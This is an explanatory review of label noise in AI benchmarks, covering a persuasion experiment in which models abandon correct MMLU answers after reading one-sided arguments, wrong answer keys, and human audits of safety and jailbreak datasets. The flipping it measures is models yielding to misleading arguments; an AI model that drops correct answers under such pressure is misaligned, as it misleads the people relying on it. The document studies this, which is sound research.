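Label errors in other kinds of benchmark have penalised models for good answers. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose the better of two chatbot responses. A language-model judge confirmed 191 errors in the test split, and models trained on human preferences tended to agree with the judge rather than the recorded label. The number of errors depended heavily on the judge, since at least two of three judges supported only 118 and all three supported only 38. Models and judges may also share preferences that people do not have.

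Scoring errors compressed the difference between two models on a physics test. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 originally scored 47.28% and 47.03% on a set of expert-written questions. After experts audited the items and the grading, the scores rose to 78.66% and 75.65%, and the gap widened from a quarter of a percentage point to three points. Both original scores were about 60% of the corrected ones, as one would expect if a large share of the items gave no credit for a right answer. Faulty grading software caused some of the errors, so wrong answer keys account for only part of the change.

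### The "Who Flips?" experiment

In June 2026, Nikeghbal and colleagues published the largest test of this kind discussed here. They drew 36 questions from each of the 57 MMLU subjects, 2,052 in all, and asked seven models to argue for every wrong option in one, three, five and ten sentences. In a fresh session, a model answered the question, and if its answer matched the key, it read one of the arguments and answered again. A second answer that differed from the key counted as a flip, even if the model switched to an option that the argument had not defended. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning modes.

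The writing prompt required each argument to open by declaring the assigned option correct, reject all the other options, and stay committed until the last sentence. It also banned words such as "however" and "although". Models were instructed to return a fixed refusal marker if they could not comply, and the researchers excluded the items where they did so.

| Model | Refusals | Own arguments, all lengths | Own arguments, ten sentences | Other models' arguments, ten sentences | MaxFlip |
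|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.3% | 97.3% | 96.8% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17.1% | 75.8% | 79.3% | 83.3% | 94.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 11.0% | 64.3% | 71.9% | 61.7% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.3% | 39.3% | 45.8% | 48.8% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.1% | 23.4% | 21.3% | 15.5% | 23.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 4.6% | 23.0% | 20.7% | 18.1% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 13.1% | 17.5% | 15.7% | 13.6% | 28.1% |

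The last four columns show flip rates. The final column is for MaxFlip, a set of especially effective arguments that Nikeghbal and colleagues selected from all seven writers.

The refusal marker removes one kind of off-target item, and the ban on hedging probably prevents some concessions. Neither confirms which side a text supports, and the paper doesn't describe a test that does. A model can follow the rule about the opening sentence and declare Saturn correct, then explain why Jupiter turns faster. Nikeghbal and colleagues released their challenge records along with MaxFlip, so other researchers can have readers who don't know the assigned positions check a sample.

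The noise rate of these arguments is therefore unknown, but the results limit how high it can be. Since f cannot exceed 100%, the formula for flip rates implies that e(1 − g) is at most 1 − m. Llama-3.1-8B flipped on 97.3% of its own arguments, so its e(1 − g) is at most 2.7%. If opposite-side items flipped it only 2% of the time, at most about 2.8% of its arguments could be on the wrong side.

A set that clean would be surprising from a small model that refused 41.3% of its assignments. More likely, Llama-3.1-8B gives up its answer almost regardless of the argument's content. The prompt encourages this, because it introduces every argument as reasoning that "supports another choice to be correct" and puts the assigned option's label before the text. A control with arguments deliberately written for the right answer would settle the question by measuring g directly.

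Label noise cannot account for the main result, the 80-point spread between models. About 82% of Qwen3.5-35B's arguments would have to be opposite-side items that never flip the model to bring a true flip rate of 97.3% down to its recorded 17.5%. The order of the three most stable models is much less certain. Qwen3.5-35B was the most stable when it read its own arguments or those of other models, but GPT-5.1 was the most stable on MaxFlip. GPT-5.1 and Gemma flipped at almost the same rate on their own arguments, but Gemma flipped more often on those of other models. Label noise could contribute to these changes, and so could differences in how well each model writes.

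The models also faced different sets of items, because items were excluded when a model refused to write the argument. GPT-5.1 wrote almost every argument requested, while Llama-3.1-8B left out two in five. Models refused only slightly more often on questions they later answered correctly (13.5% on average, against 11.6% on the others), so the exclusions were not concentrated on questions the models knew. The remaining items could still over-represent options that are easy to defend, which would raise the flip rates of models that refuse often.

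#### Comparisons that noise affects more or less

Some comparisons in the experiment use the same arguments in both conditions. In one, the researchers added a sentence telling the model that it had written the argument in an earlier session. This raised every model's flip rate, by 7.1 points on average and by 18.7 points for Qwen3.5-4B. A difference in label noise cannot have caused the increase, because the arguments were identical with and without the added sentence. At most, opposite-side items make the measured effect somewhat smaller or larger than the effect on valid items.

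Comparisons between writers are more vulnerable to wrong labels. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote the arguments, the other six models flipped only 24% of the time on average, compared with about 40% across all the arguments they read from other models. Nikeghbal and colleagues interpret this as a difference in persuasiveness. Arguments that failed to support their assigned side would also lower the flip rate. But even if such arguments never flipped a model and the other writers made no errors, 40% of Llama-3.1-8B's arguments would have to support the right answer to explain the whole gap, so weak arguments probably explain most of it.

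Wrong labels can also distort comparisons between argument lengths. Average flip rates stayed between 47.3% and 50.2% as the arguments grew from one sentence to ten. Longer arguments may be more persuasive but also more likely to drift into arguing the other side, in which case the two effects would partly cancel. However, the two smaller Qwen models flipped about ten percentage points more often on the longest arguments than on the shortest, so any cancellation was incomplete for them.

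Label noise could also explain part of the difference in flip rates between subjects. Nine of the ten subjects with the lowest flip rates were in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, with elementary mathematics lowest at 20.9%. Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest that false arguments are less plausible in these subjects because people and models can check the answers. They also found that models succeeded less often at writing the assigned arguments in subjects with low flip rates. If models that struggle to defend a wrong answer sometimes argue for the right one instead, opposite-side items would be more common in mathematics and would lower its measured flip rates further. For example, with 30% noise and g = 0, a true flip rate of 30% would be measured as 21%. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

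### Keeping the arguments that work best

Builders who want a harder test may keep only the arguments that succeed in flipping models. This changes the mixture of errors. If a share s of the items flips models at rate h and the remaining items flip them at rate r, the first group makes up this share of all successful flips:

sh / (sh + (1 − s)r).

Opposite-side items account for very few flips. If they make up 10% of a dataset and flip models 2% of the time, while valid items do so 40% of the time, they cause 0.2 of the 36.2 flips expected per 100 items, or about 0.6%. Items with wrong answer keys are overrepresented among flips, because an argument for an option that is actually right tends to succeed. If 5% of items have wrong keys and flip models 90% of the time, against 25% for the rest, they cause 4.5 of the 28.25 flips expected per 100 items, or about 16%.

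Audits of ordinary exam questions also find more wrong keys among items that builders select because models get them "wrong". *From Small to Large* (2026) describes an audit of medical questions in which one language model looked for faulty keys and a second reviewer tried to defend each key. The audit rejected 60 of the 445 keys on which four leading models disagreed (13%). It rejected 59 of the 94 keys (63%) for questions that all twelve tested models missed and to which at least eight gave the same other answer. No person checked these verdicts, and models can share a mistaken belief, so 63% may be too high. Removing all the rejected questions raised every model's score by two to three points but hardly changed the models' ranking.

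*MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) is a corrected set of questions about long documents. Its corrections come from questions that one system answered confidently but scored zero on. Checking such questions is an efficient way to find errors, but the share of errors among them is not a reliable estimate of the error rate in the whole dataset. The same is true of any set of arguments that a benchmark builder has selected for their effect.

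#### How MaxFlip selects its arguments

MaxFlip contains one argument for each question. Nikeghbal and colleagues pooled the ten-sentence arguments, up to 21 per question from seven writers and three wrong options, and kept the one that flipped the most models. The average flip rate rose from 50.2% on the models' own arguments to 61.5% on MaxFlip. Qwen3.5-9B's rate rose the most, by 23.6 points. GPT-5.1's rose by 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant. GPT-5.1 wrote 24.4% of the selected arguments, and Llama-3.1-8B wrote 3.7%.

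An opposite-side item should rarely survive this selection, because it must have at least as many successes as every other candidate. The exception is a tie, which the researchers broke at random. Llama-3.1-8B flips on almost any candidate, so on a question where the other six models don't flip, most candidates may have exactly one success each. A random choice among them keeps an opposite-side item about as often as such items occur in the pool. Any opposite-side items left in MaxFlip are therefore likely to be on the questions where models flip least, such as those in mathematics.

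The researchers also scored MaxFlip on the seven models they had used to select it. Choosing the best of many candidates raises the score even when all are equally good. If seven models each flipped independently half the time, an argument would flip 3.5 of them on average, but the best of 21 equally good arguments would flip an average of 5.9, or 84%. The actual models were far from independent and the increase was much smaller, but part of it could still come from chance matches between particular arguments and models. Selecting arguments with some of the models and scoring them on the others would show how much of the increase remains.

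### Answer-key errors in MMLU

The number of wrong answer keys a persuasion test inherits depends on the dataset its questions come from. The most detailed count for MMLU is in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024). Fourteen experts examined 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects, looked for each question's original source and classified any fault they found. Weighted by subject size, the results imply that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty.

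Only some of these faults make an argument for a "wrong" option sound. The recorded answer is wrong in an estimated 1.42% of questions. In another 1.54%, more than one option is correct, so a model can switch from the recorded answer to an equally good one. The most common fault is an unclear question (2.47%), which may make models less certain without making any particular argument right.

Other datasets have comparable problems. *Jais 3* (2026) reports that an audit by three language models removed 6.0% of the questions in an MMLU-style test in Arabic dialects, about half of them because the recorded answer was wrong. The audit covered only questions that at least one strong model had missed, so the true share of faulty questions could be higher. Smaller selections from MMLU itself can have far fewer faulty questions. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) matched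 373 questions from its MMLU sample with those that Gema and colleagues had checked, and only nine (2.4%) were faulty.

"Who Flips?" drew the same number of questions from every subject, which gives small subjects with many errors more weight than they have in MMLU as a whole. The unweighted counts are therefore the better guide to how many wrong keys its sample contains. Gema and colleagues found 107 wrong keys among 5,700 questions, or 1.9%, so a sample of 2,052 questions would contain about 39. Virology accounts for 33 of the 107, and college chemistry for 21.

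#### Which faulty questions reach the challenge

A question counts toward the flip rate only if the model first gives the recorded answer. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly fails this condition and is not shown the argument. Suppose that 5% of questions have wrong keys, and that a model gives the recorded answer on 20% of those and on 85% of the others. Questions with wrong keys then make up only 1.2% of the questions that count. With the flip rates of 90% and 25% used above, they account for about 4% of successful flips, compared with 16% without this condition.

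This protection fails if a model has memorised the faulty answers. Gema and colleagues suspected memorisation because, in professional law and formal logic, some models matched the recorded answer about as often on faulty questions as on sound ones, or more often. This is weak evidence that models memorised wrong keys, because only three of the 31 faulty questions in those subjects had a wrong key. Another 20 had more than one correct option, and a model could choose the recorded one without having seen the test. Land (2026) reports stronger evidence from a different kind of model, a reward model, in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. It agreed with detected wrong labels 78% of the time, while comparable models did so 38% of the time.

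MaxFlip's selection keeps one argument for each question, so it adds no questions with wrong keys, but it still raises the share of faulty items. A question with a wrong key has three options marked as wrong, and usually only one of them is the true answer. About a third of the arguments on such a question are therefore sound before selection, and the sound one is likely to be selected. If 1.9% of the questions have wrong keys, selection could raise the share of arguments that defend a true answer from about 0.6% to 1.9%. In virology, the share could rise from 11% to 33%. These figures are only a rough guide, because the condition that models first give the recorded answer would change them.

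#### Virology's high flip rate

Virology's flip rate was 69.2%, the sixth highest of all the subjects, and its error rate is by far the highest. Wrong answer keys could help explain the flips, because the experiment also counts a model's correction of a wrong recorded answer as a flip.

| Subject | Flip rate | Faulty questions per 100 | Wrong key | More than one correct option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
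| Moral disputes | 80.8% | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Security studies | 80.6% | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Professional law | 74.7% | 18 | 2 | 11 |
| Moral scenarios | 74.1% | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Human aging | 72.1% | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Virology | 69.2% | 57 | 33 | 4 |
| Abstract algebra | 34.9% | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Conceptual physics | 34.2% | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Elementary mathematics | 20.9% | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The other subjects show little evidence of a general link between wrong keys and flip rates. Moral disputes and security studies had the highest flip rates with almost no wrong keys, while abstract algebra had a low flip rate with six wrong keys per 100. Without virology, the ten subjects with the highest flip rates average 1.2 wrong keys per 100, and the ten with the lowest average 1.5. College chemistry has 21 wrong keys per 100 but is not among the ten with the highest flip rates. Faults of all kinds are more common in the high-flip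 group (7.6 per 100 without virology, against 3.2), so unclear questions may matter more than wrong keys. Subjects open to interpretation could also produce both unclear questions and plausible counter-arguments, without one causing the other.

Wrong answer keys could raise the flip rate for virology. If models reached the challenge equally often on questions with right and wrong keys, 11% of the virology arguments would defend the true answer. Even if all of those caused flips, the flip rate on the other arguments would be about 65%, so the errors would add only four percentage points. The effect would be larger if models that had given a false answer tended to correct themselves after any argument, since every change of answer counts as a flip. If every argument on questions with wrong keys caused a flip, the rate on the rest would be 54%, and the errors would add 15 points. Strong models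 often don't give the wrong recorded answer in the first place, so fewer of these questions would reach the challenge and either effect would be smaller.

A direct test would take little work. Researchers could match the questions in the released challenge records with those that Gema and colleagues checked, remove the faulty ones and recalculate the flip rate for each subject. The experiment included only 36 virology questions, of which about 15 would be sound, so researchers would probably need to run the protocol on more of them to measure the difference with any precision.

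Small samples also limit what the original MMLU audit can show about rankings. Gema and colleagues report that when they counted only sound virology questions, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to joint first, and its accuracy rose from 57% to 93%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from first to fifth, although its accuracy rose from 60% to 91%. Only 43 questions were sound, so the two models' final scores differ by a single answer. The change in order is therefore not clear evidence of damage from faulty questions, though the increase of more than 30 points in both scores is.

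In another of their examples, human sexuality, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 91% to 43% when they removed the 17 faulty questions out of 100. Removing those questions cannot explain the drop, because a model that was right on 91% of the full set could have been wrong on at most 9 of the remaining 83. An error in the scoring or in the model's recorded answers is a more likely cause.

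## Human audits of generated and safety-labelled data

Correcting a score for label noise requires an estimate of the noise rate, but researchers have rarely measured it by having people read arguments that language models wrote for assigned positions. They have more often checked datasets with labels such as "safe" and "unsafe", and the results depend heavily on which items people read and what they know when they read them.

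### Reading arguments written to order

Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, studied whether language models respond differently to users with different politics. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write arguments about the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, a political questionnaire, from five political orientations ranging from radical left to radical right. For each proposition and orientation, the model wrote three supporting and three opposing arguments, 1,860 in all. Users with different politics might take the same side for different reasons. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user might oppose it because the state is overreaching.

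Five annotators read 100 generated arguments and recovered the intended stance in 96 of them. If the other four were all mislabelled, the 95% confidence interval for the noise rate is 1.6% to 9.8%, or roughly 30 to 180 of the 1,860 arguments. But the annotators may have misread some of the four that were clear, and others may have been off-target, so 4% is not an estimate of how often the model argued the opposite side.

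Yuan and colleagues found no wrong-side arguments among 200 written by GPT-3, a much weaker model. Four exceptions in 100 against none in 200 would be unlikely if the two sets had the same noise rate. The difference might have arisen because Yuan's raters knew which side each argument was supposed to take, or because the political assignments were harder. A radical-left argument for a free-market proposition has to start from values that usually lead to the opposite conclusion, and a reader may mistake the values for the stance. A sample of 100 contains only about ten arguments for each combination of orientation and side, too few to tell whether errors are concentrated in such cases.

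Elbouanani's team also inspected 100 complete conversations, in which a simulated user defended its assigned position for five turns. In 94 of them, the user kept to its position, the arguments responded to the previous message and nobody became repetitive, so at most six users abandoned their side.

*Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) compares people's stance labels for prompts that users might send to a chatbot with the labels the prompts were built to have. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete, was 0.97 for prompts written by a language model and 0.84 for real ones. Prompts are not arguments, but the result suggests that people can usually identify the side of a generated text when it has one. If they often fail to find the assigned side in a set of generated arguments, the problem is more likely to lie in the texts than in the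 readers.

### What a sound audit involves

An auditor should first draw a separate random sample from each assigned side, because the two sides can have different noise rates. The auditor then gives readers the claim and the text but withholds the assigned position, the writing prompt and any file name that reveals either. For an exam question, readers see all the options without the answer key and choose the one that the text supports, even if they know it is false. For example, a reader who knows that Jupiter turns faster should still choose "Saturn" for the argument that uses flattening to support Saturn.

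Readers also need an "unclear" option. Suppose that 10% of the texts take no side and readers have to choose between "for" and "against". About half of their guesses on these texts will match the intended label by luck, so the audit will miss about half of these errors, or 5% of all texts. It will wrongly record the other half as texts that argue the opposite side.

Some kinds of text need a second reader more than others. *RFEval* (2026) had people identify which answer a model's written reasoning supported, and pairs of readers agreed almost completely, with a kappa of 0.921. The options were distinct and the reasoning usually led to one of them, but the readers could also see the correct answer, so the test was not blind. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) had four graduate students label 40 statements from deliberations as opposing, neutral or supporting, and all four agreed on only 37.5% of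 them. Agreement on arguments about debatable claims probably falls between these two cases, since the writer is told to take a side but may add concessions.

If only one person reads the texts, that reader's mistakes can outnumber the label errors. If 2% of labels are wrong and the reader misjudges 3% of texts at random, the reader will dispute about 4.9% of the labels, and 60% of those disputes will be unfounded. Two people should therefore read each text independently, and a third should settle the cases where they differ from each other or from the intended label. The third reader should not know which kind of disagreement occurred.

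*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes such a blind second reading. An automatic grader and a human labeller had disagreed about whether 84 model responses showed a successful jailbreak, in which someone gets a model to bypass its safety training. New reviewers saw only the request and the response, and they reversed 18 of the 84 human labels (21%). Nobody re-read the responses on which the grader and the labeller had agreed, so this figure is not the error rate of the whole dataset. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) acknowledges the same gap in its check of stance labels, which covered only arguments that the best models had labelled differently from the annotators. Re-reading a random sample of the undisputed items would fill this gap.

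That study also found a few arguments that the annotator and the model both got wrong. Usually the sentence made an argument, but its side was unclear out of context. An audit report should separate such items from those that argue for the opposite side. *RankJudge* (2026), which covers generated conversations with a planted flaw, similarly sorts items into "clean", "ambiguous" and "noise". Its categories are more useful here than its counts, because its annotators knew which flaw to look for and read only 20 pairs of conversations that an earlier step had marked as suspect.

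### How many items to read

If a share e of the labels is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n items contains no errors is (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>. The highest noise rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence is the value of e for which this chance equals 5%:

e = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>.

For 100 items this gives 2.95%, so the noise rate could still be about 3% even if an audit finds no errors. A common shortcut, the rule of three, is to divide 3 by the number of items. The table shows the upper limits for several sample sizes, including samples with one or two errors.

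| Items read | No errors found | One error found | Two errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

These limits are one-sided, which suits estimating how high the error rate could be. For a sample of 100 with no errors, the upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval is slightly higher, at about 3.6%.

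An auditor who wants an upper limit on the error rate for each assigned side has to apply the table to each side separately. A sample of 100 split evenly has only 50 items per side, so if the auditor finds no errors on one side, its error rate could still be as high as 5.8%. In the earlier example, where 2% of the "for" assignments and 10% of the "against" assignments produced the wrong side, a sample of 50 "against" items would almost certainly include errors, but a sample of 50 "for" items would include none 36% of the time.

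The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful when several arguments concern the same claim. If the writing model overlooks the "not" in a claim, it may do so in every argument about it. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of sampled items per claim and ρ measures how similar items about one claim are. With four arguments on each of 25 claims and ρ = 0.3, a sample of 100 carries as much information as about 53 independent items, so finding no errors is still consistent with a noise rate of up to about 5.5%. Sampling one argument per claim avoids the problem. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, found no errors among 178 claims and gives the corresponding interval for reference only. According to its full title, a correction for clusters removed one of the study's findings.

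Auditors sometimes read more of the items that look suspicious, which is efficient as long as they then weight the results by each group's share of the dataset. Suppose a filter flags 100 of 1,000 arguments. An auditor reads 50 flagged arguments and finds 20 wrong labels, then reads 50 of the others and finds one. The raw error rate is 21%, but flagged arguments make up only a tenth of the dataset, so the weighted estimate is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 2% = 5.8%. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) applies such weighting to flaws that people had confirmed. In several cases, automatic scanners had flagged a large share of records, but people found few or no faults in them.

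### Four audits of safety labels

Four audits from 2026 differ in which items people read and what happened to disputed labels. None of the datasets consists of arguments for assigned positions, so their error rates are not estimates for such arguments, but the lessons about procedure still apply.

In *ATBench*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) audited generated records of AI agents, language models that carry out tasks with software tools. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a collection of chatbot requests marked as harmful or safe. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) used debates between language models to find doubtful labels in BeaverTails and ToxicChat, two datasets of chatbot exchanges. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes in *The state of AI for security* how it checked its Deception Benchmark,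 a set of generated code samples released in September 2026.

| Audit | What people read | What they knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | All 1,000 records | The existing label | 5 safe-or-unsafe verdicts changed |
| Ferrao and colleagues | 1,275 prompts that classifiers found difficult | The prompt only | 72.5% agreement with the original labels |
| Suleymanov and colleagues | Items whose label the system disputed | The system's reasoning | 14.67% of labels changed in BeaverTails and 14.44% in ToxicChat |
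| AWS | 100 random scored samples, plus unresolved disputes | Not specified in AWS's post | No errors in the 100 samples |

#### Reviewers who can see the label

The labels on the agent records began as instructions, as do the labels on arguments written to defend assigned positions. The generator started from a type of risk and an intended outcome, safe or unsafe, and wrote the user's request, the agent's actions and the tools' responses to fit. It also produced safe and unsafe versions of the same scenario. Software checks and a language model filtered the records before people read them.

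Two reviewers read each record, and a third settled disagreements. They changed four verdicts from unsafe to safe and one from safe to unsafe, which left 503 safe records and 497 unsafe ones. There must have been 500 of each before the audit, so the error rates were 0.8% for the unsafe labels and 0.2% for the safe ones. Five errors are too few to show that one label was less reliable than the other.

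Because human reviewers read the whole dataset, the overall rate of 0.5% has no sampling error. It could still be too low if the reviewers missed wrong labels, and the procedure made that more likely. All five reviewers belonged to the author team, and they judged whether each record supported the label it already had. A reviewer who sees a plausible label first may accept it without considering which label they would have chosen on their own.

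Each unsafe record also has a more detailed label that gives one of 14 failure modes, such as an action that the agent took without confirmation. Reviewers revised 67 of these 497 labels (13.5%). When three graduate students independently labelled 50 of the unsafe records, their choices differed from the corrected labels 32.7% of the time. Some of this disagreement is a matter of judgment, because several failure modes are close in meaning. But the comparison suggests that people disagree with more labels when they choose their own than when they review existing ones. The students labelled only records already marked as unsafe, so they did not independently check the safe-or-unsafe verdicts.

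The 0.5% rate also describes the records left after filtering, and Li and colleagues do not present it as the share of all generated records that missed their intended outcome. A benchmark builder who filters arguments before an audit should likewise report how many the filter removed, because the final noise rate measures only the errors that remain.

#### Re-reading difficult or disputed items

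Ferrao and colleagues came closer to a blind reader test. Six students saw only the text of each prompt, described what the user wanted, and rated the prompt on a four-point scale from "completely safe" to "completely harmful". The two middle options let them express doubt, but the researchers merged the four ratings into "safe" and "harmful" for the comparison with WildGuardMix. Students could also flag a prompt for removal if it was too ambiguous. The researchers dropped 222 of the 1,946 annotations (11.4%), mainly because of these flags. Leaving out unclear items tends to raise the reported agreement, so an audit should state how many it left out.

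The students' labels differed from the original labels on 27.5% of the prompts. Students changed the label from "safe" to "harmful" on 15.2% of prompts and from "harmful" to "safe" on 12.3%. Changes from safe to harmful were more common among adversarial prompts, which disguise a request with a story or a role (18.7%, compared with 7.0% for other prompts). These two figures are consistent with the overall 15.2% only if they are shares of all prompts in each group, although the paper's wording suggests that they are shares of the prompts originally labelled safe.

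The researchers deliberately picked difficult prompts, so this figure is not the noise rate of WildGuardMix. They trained three classifiers on part of the dataset and kept prompts whose average predicted probability of harm was between 0.35 and 0.65. About 70% of the selected prompts were adversarial.

Much of the students' 27.5% disagreement with the original labels may be the ordinary difference between two people judging a hard case, rather than errors in those labels. When several students labelled the same prompt, their kappa was only 0.55. If safe and harmful labels were about equally common, two students would have disagreed with each other on roughly 22% of prompts, which is not far below 27.5%. The new labels still seem somewhat better on average. With the prompts and training method held fixed, a classifier trained on them reached an average F1 score (a measure that combines missed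 cases and false alarms) of 0.811, compared with 0.800 for the original labels.

Blind readers will probably disagree more often about arguments with disguised or mixed stances. An audit that oversamples such arguments will find many label errors, but it needs to report how often its readers agreed to show how many of those errors are clear.

Suleymanov and colleagues used their system, CourtGuard, to select labels for human review. One language model argues that a chatbot's response is unsafe, a second defends the response, and a third gives a verdict. All three consult written safety policies. People reviewed only the labels that the verdict contradicted, and a label changed only if three auditors all agreed with the system's reasoning.

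Requiring unanimity keeps out most unfounded corrections if the auditors judge independently. For example, if each of three auditors accepts 90% of justified objections and 20% of mistaken ones, all three would accept 73% of the justified objections and less than 1% of the mistaken ones. But CourtGuard's auditors assessed the same argument for changing the label, so a persuasive but mistaken argument could mislead all of them. A blind reader test would avoid this, because readers would label the item before they saw any objection.

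The rates of about 14% could be too low or too high. They miss any faulty label that the system accepted, and any that the auditors did not all agree to change. Some changes may also reflect a different standard of safety rather than an error. In JailJudge, another dataset, the system flagged the label "safe" on a response that recommended cinnamon and raw eggs as a treatment for diabetes, citing a policy against presenting false information as fact. Annotators who were looking for dangerous instructions could reasonably have labelled the same response safe.

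The version of CourtGuard with the best average score disagreed with about 25% of the labels in BeaverTails and 28% in ToxicChat. If the audit used that version, the auditors upheld roughly half to three-fifths of its objections. Correcting every label it disputed would then have introduced almost as many errors as it removed, so people had to check the objections.

Differences in auditors' standards affect stance labels less than safety labels, because readers can tell whether a text supports Saturn or Jupiter without a safety policy. Before they begin, auditors should still write a rule for texts that concede most of the case and then endorse the assigned side, or they will judge such texts differently.

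#### Removing disputed items

Each sample in the Deception Benchmark is a piece of code that either has a real security flaw or looks risky but is safe. Several reviewers re-examined every label without seeing one another's decisions or the reasoning behind the original label. AWS does not say in its post that these reviewers were people, and they may well have been models, because AWS used human review only as a last resort for unresolved cases. AWS repeated the process until reviewers contested fewer than 3% of the scored samples, and aimed for fewer than 1% to remain in dispute after human review.

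When a label was disputed, AWS moved the sample to an unscored set rather than correcting the label. That set now has 5,127 of the benchmark's 14,822 samples. Its size does not show how many labels were in dispute, because the unscored samples are also there to make it harder for developers to tune their systems to the test.

Moving a sample out of the scored set avoids the risk that a correction will introduce a new wrong label. It also suits persuasion tests, where relabelling an argument that supports the right answer is pointless because the argument still can't challenge that answer. In stance classification, however, the same text can become a valid item for the other side.

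Removal has drawbacks, however. The samples that reviewers dispute are probably subtler than average, so the scored set may represent only the clearer cases. Removal can also unbalance a dataset. If the builder in the earlier example deleted the 10 faulty "for" items and the 50 faulty "against" items, 490 "for" items and 450 "against" items would remain. Wrong labels that all the reviewers agree on would also stay in the scored set.

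In AWS's final check, human reviewers read 100 randomly drawn scored samples and found no label errors. By the calculation above, this result is consistent with a noise rate of up to 3%, or about 290 of the 9,695 scored samples. It cannot confirm that fewer than 1% of labels are wrong, because a review of 100 samples would find no errors 37% of the time even if the noise rate were exactly 1%. The reviewers would have had to read 299 samples without finding an error to confirm a rate below 1%.

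The evidence is weaker still for particular kinds of sample. In 2,707 of the scored samples, a setting outside the code, such as a network rule, determines whether anyone can exploit the flaw. A random 100 would include about 28 of these, and finding no errors in 28 samples is consistent with a noise rate of about 10%. AWS also discarded samples that the tested models classified easily, and selecting hard items can concentrate label errors, as it does for persuasive arguments. Auditing each kind separately would have been more informative than auditing one random sample of the whole dataset.

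### What a safety label measures

An audit can confirm every label in a benchmark even if a model can solve it by a shortcut, as with von Klinski and colleagues' data. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) looked for such shortcuts in six benchmarks of situational safety. These tests show a model an image and a request, and the label depends on whether the request is safe in that scene. For example, asking for camera settings to photograph trains is harmless from above a rail yard but dangerous from the middle of the track. According to Barrios and Barrios, a score on such a test can come from the scene, the wording of the request or properties of the benchmark's files.

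The clearest case was the chat part of the MSSBench benchmark, where unsafe images tended to be larger. A rule that called an image unsafe if its longest side exceeded 640 pixels was right on 82.3% of cases. It matched or beat six of the seven commercial models tested, and only Claude Opus 5.5 did clearly better, with 88.4%. Barrios and Barrios then released a corrected selection of cases on which the size rule performs at chance, though other file properties still weakly predict the label.

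In another benchmark, HoliSafe, the request alone predicted which item of a safe and unsafe pair was riskier about as well as the scene did. The researchers distinguish this from a leak through the files because a dangerous request is a legitimate part of the task. A model that relies on the request may deserve its score, but the score is not evidence that the model understood the image.

The rail example also shows that a model's correct label may say little about how it behaves. LFM2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, labelled the scene on the track as unsafe when the researchers asked for a verdict. When they asked only the user's question, it explained shutter speeds without mentioning the danger.

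Arguments written for assigned positions may contain similar clues. The writing model might produce shorter texts when it argues for a false answer, or use certain opening phrases for only one side. A blind reader test will not reveal this, since readers can identify the side correctly whether or not such a clue exists. The builder can look for clues by training a simple classifier only on features such as length and opening words, then testing it on claims outside its training data. If the classifier predicts the assigned side much better than chance, a detector could score well without understanding the arguments.

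A second classifier should see only the claim or question. It will beat chance if most of the arguments about a claim take the same side. Builders can prevent this by requesting equal numbers of arguments for and against every claim, as Yuan and colleagues did in the generated part of their dataset. When an audit finds a faulty argument, builders can keep the numbers equal by also removing an argument for the opposite side of the same claim.

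## Automatic filters and their errors

People can read a few hundred arguments, but some benchmarks contain far more. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, generated about 80,000 for DuET-PD, a test of how models respond to correct and misleading persuasion. At that scale, builders depend on automatic filters. Some filters are instructions in the writing prompt that prevent faulty texts, and others are programs that check the finished text. Neither kind finds errors in the answer key, because both check only the text's stance.

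### Safeguards in the writing prompt

Builders can start by telling the model to return a fixed marker if it cannot write the argument, as Nikeghbal and colleagues did in "Who Flips?". Software then removes every item that contains the marker. Without a marker, a refusal comes back as ordinary prose, and the builder has to search for typical phrases such as "I cannot". The marker catches open refusals but misses texts that drift to the opposite position, because in those the model never declined the task.

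A persuasion prompt should let the model return a marker such as "N/A" only if it is unable or unwilling to write the assigned text. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks claims by having a model write arguments for and against each one. Its prompt instructs the model to return "N/A" unless it thinks there is a valid and convincing argument. That suits a system meant to find the truth, but in a persuasion test it would encourage the model to decline most assignments, because a false option rarely has a valid argument in its favour.

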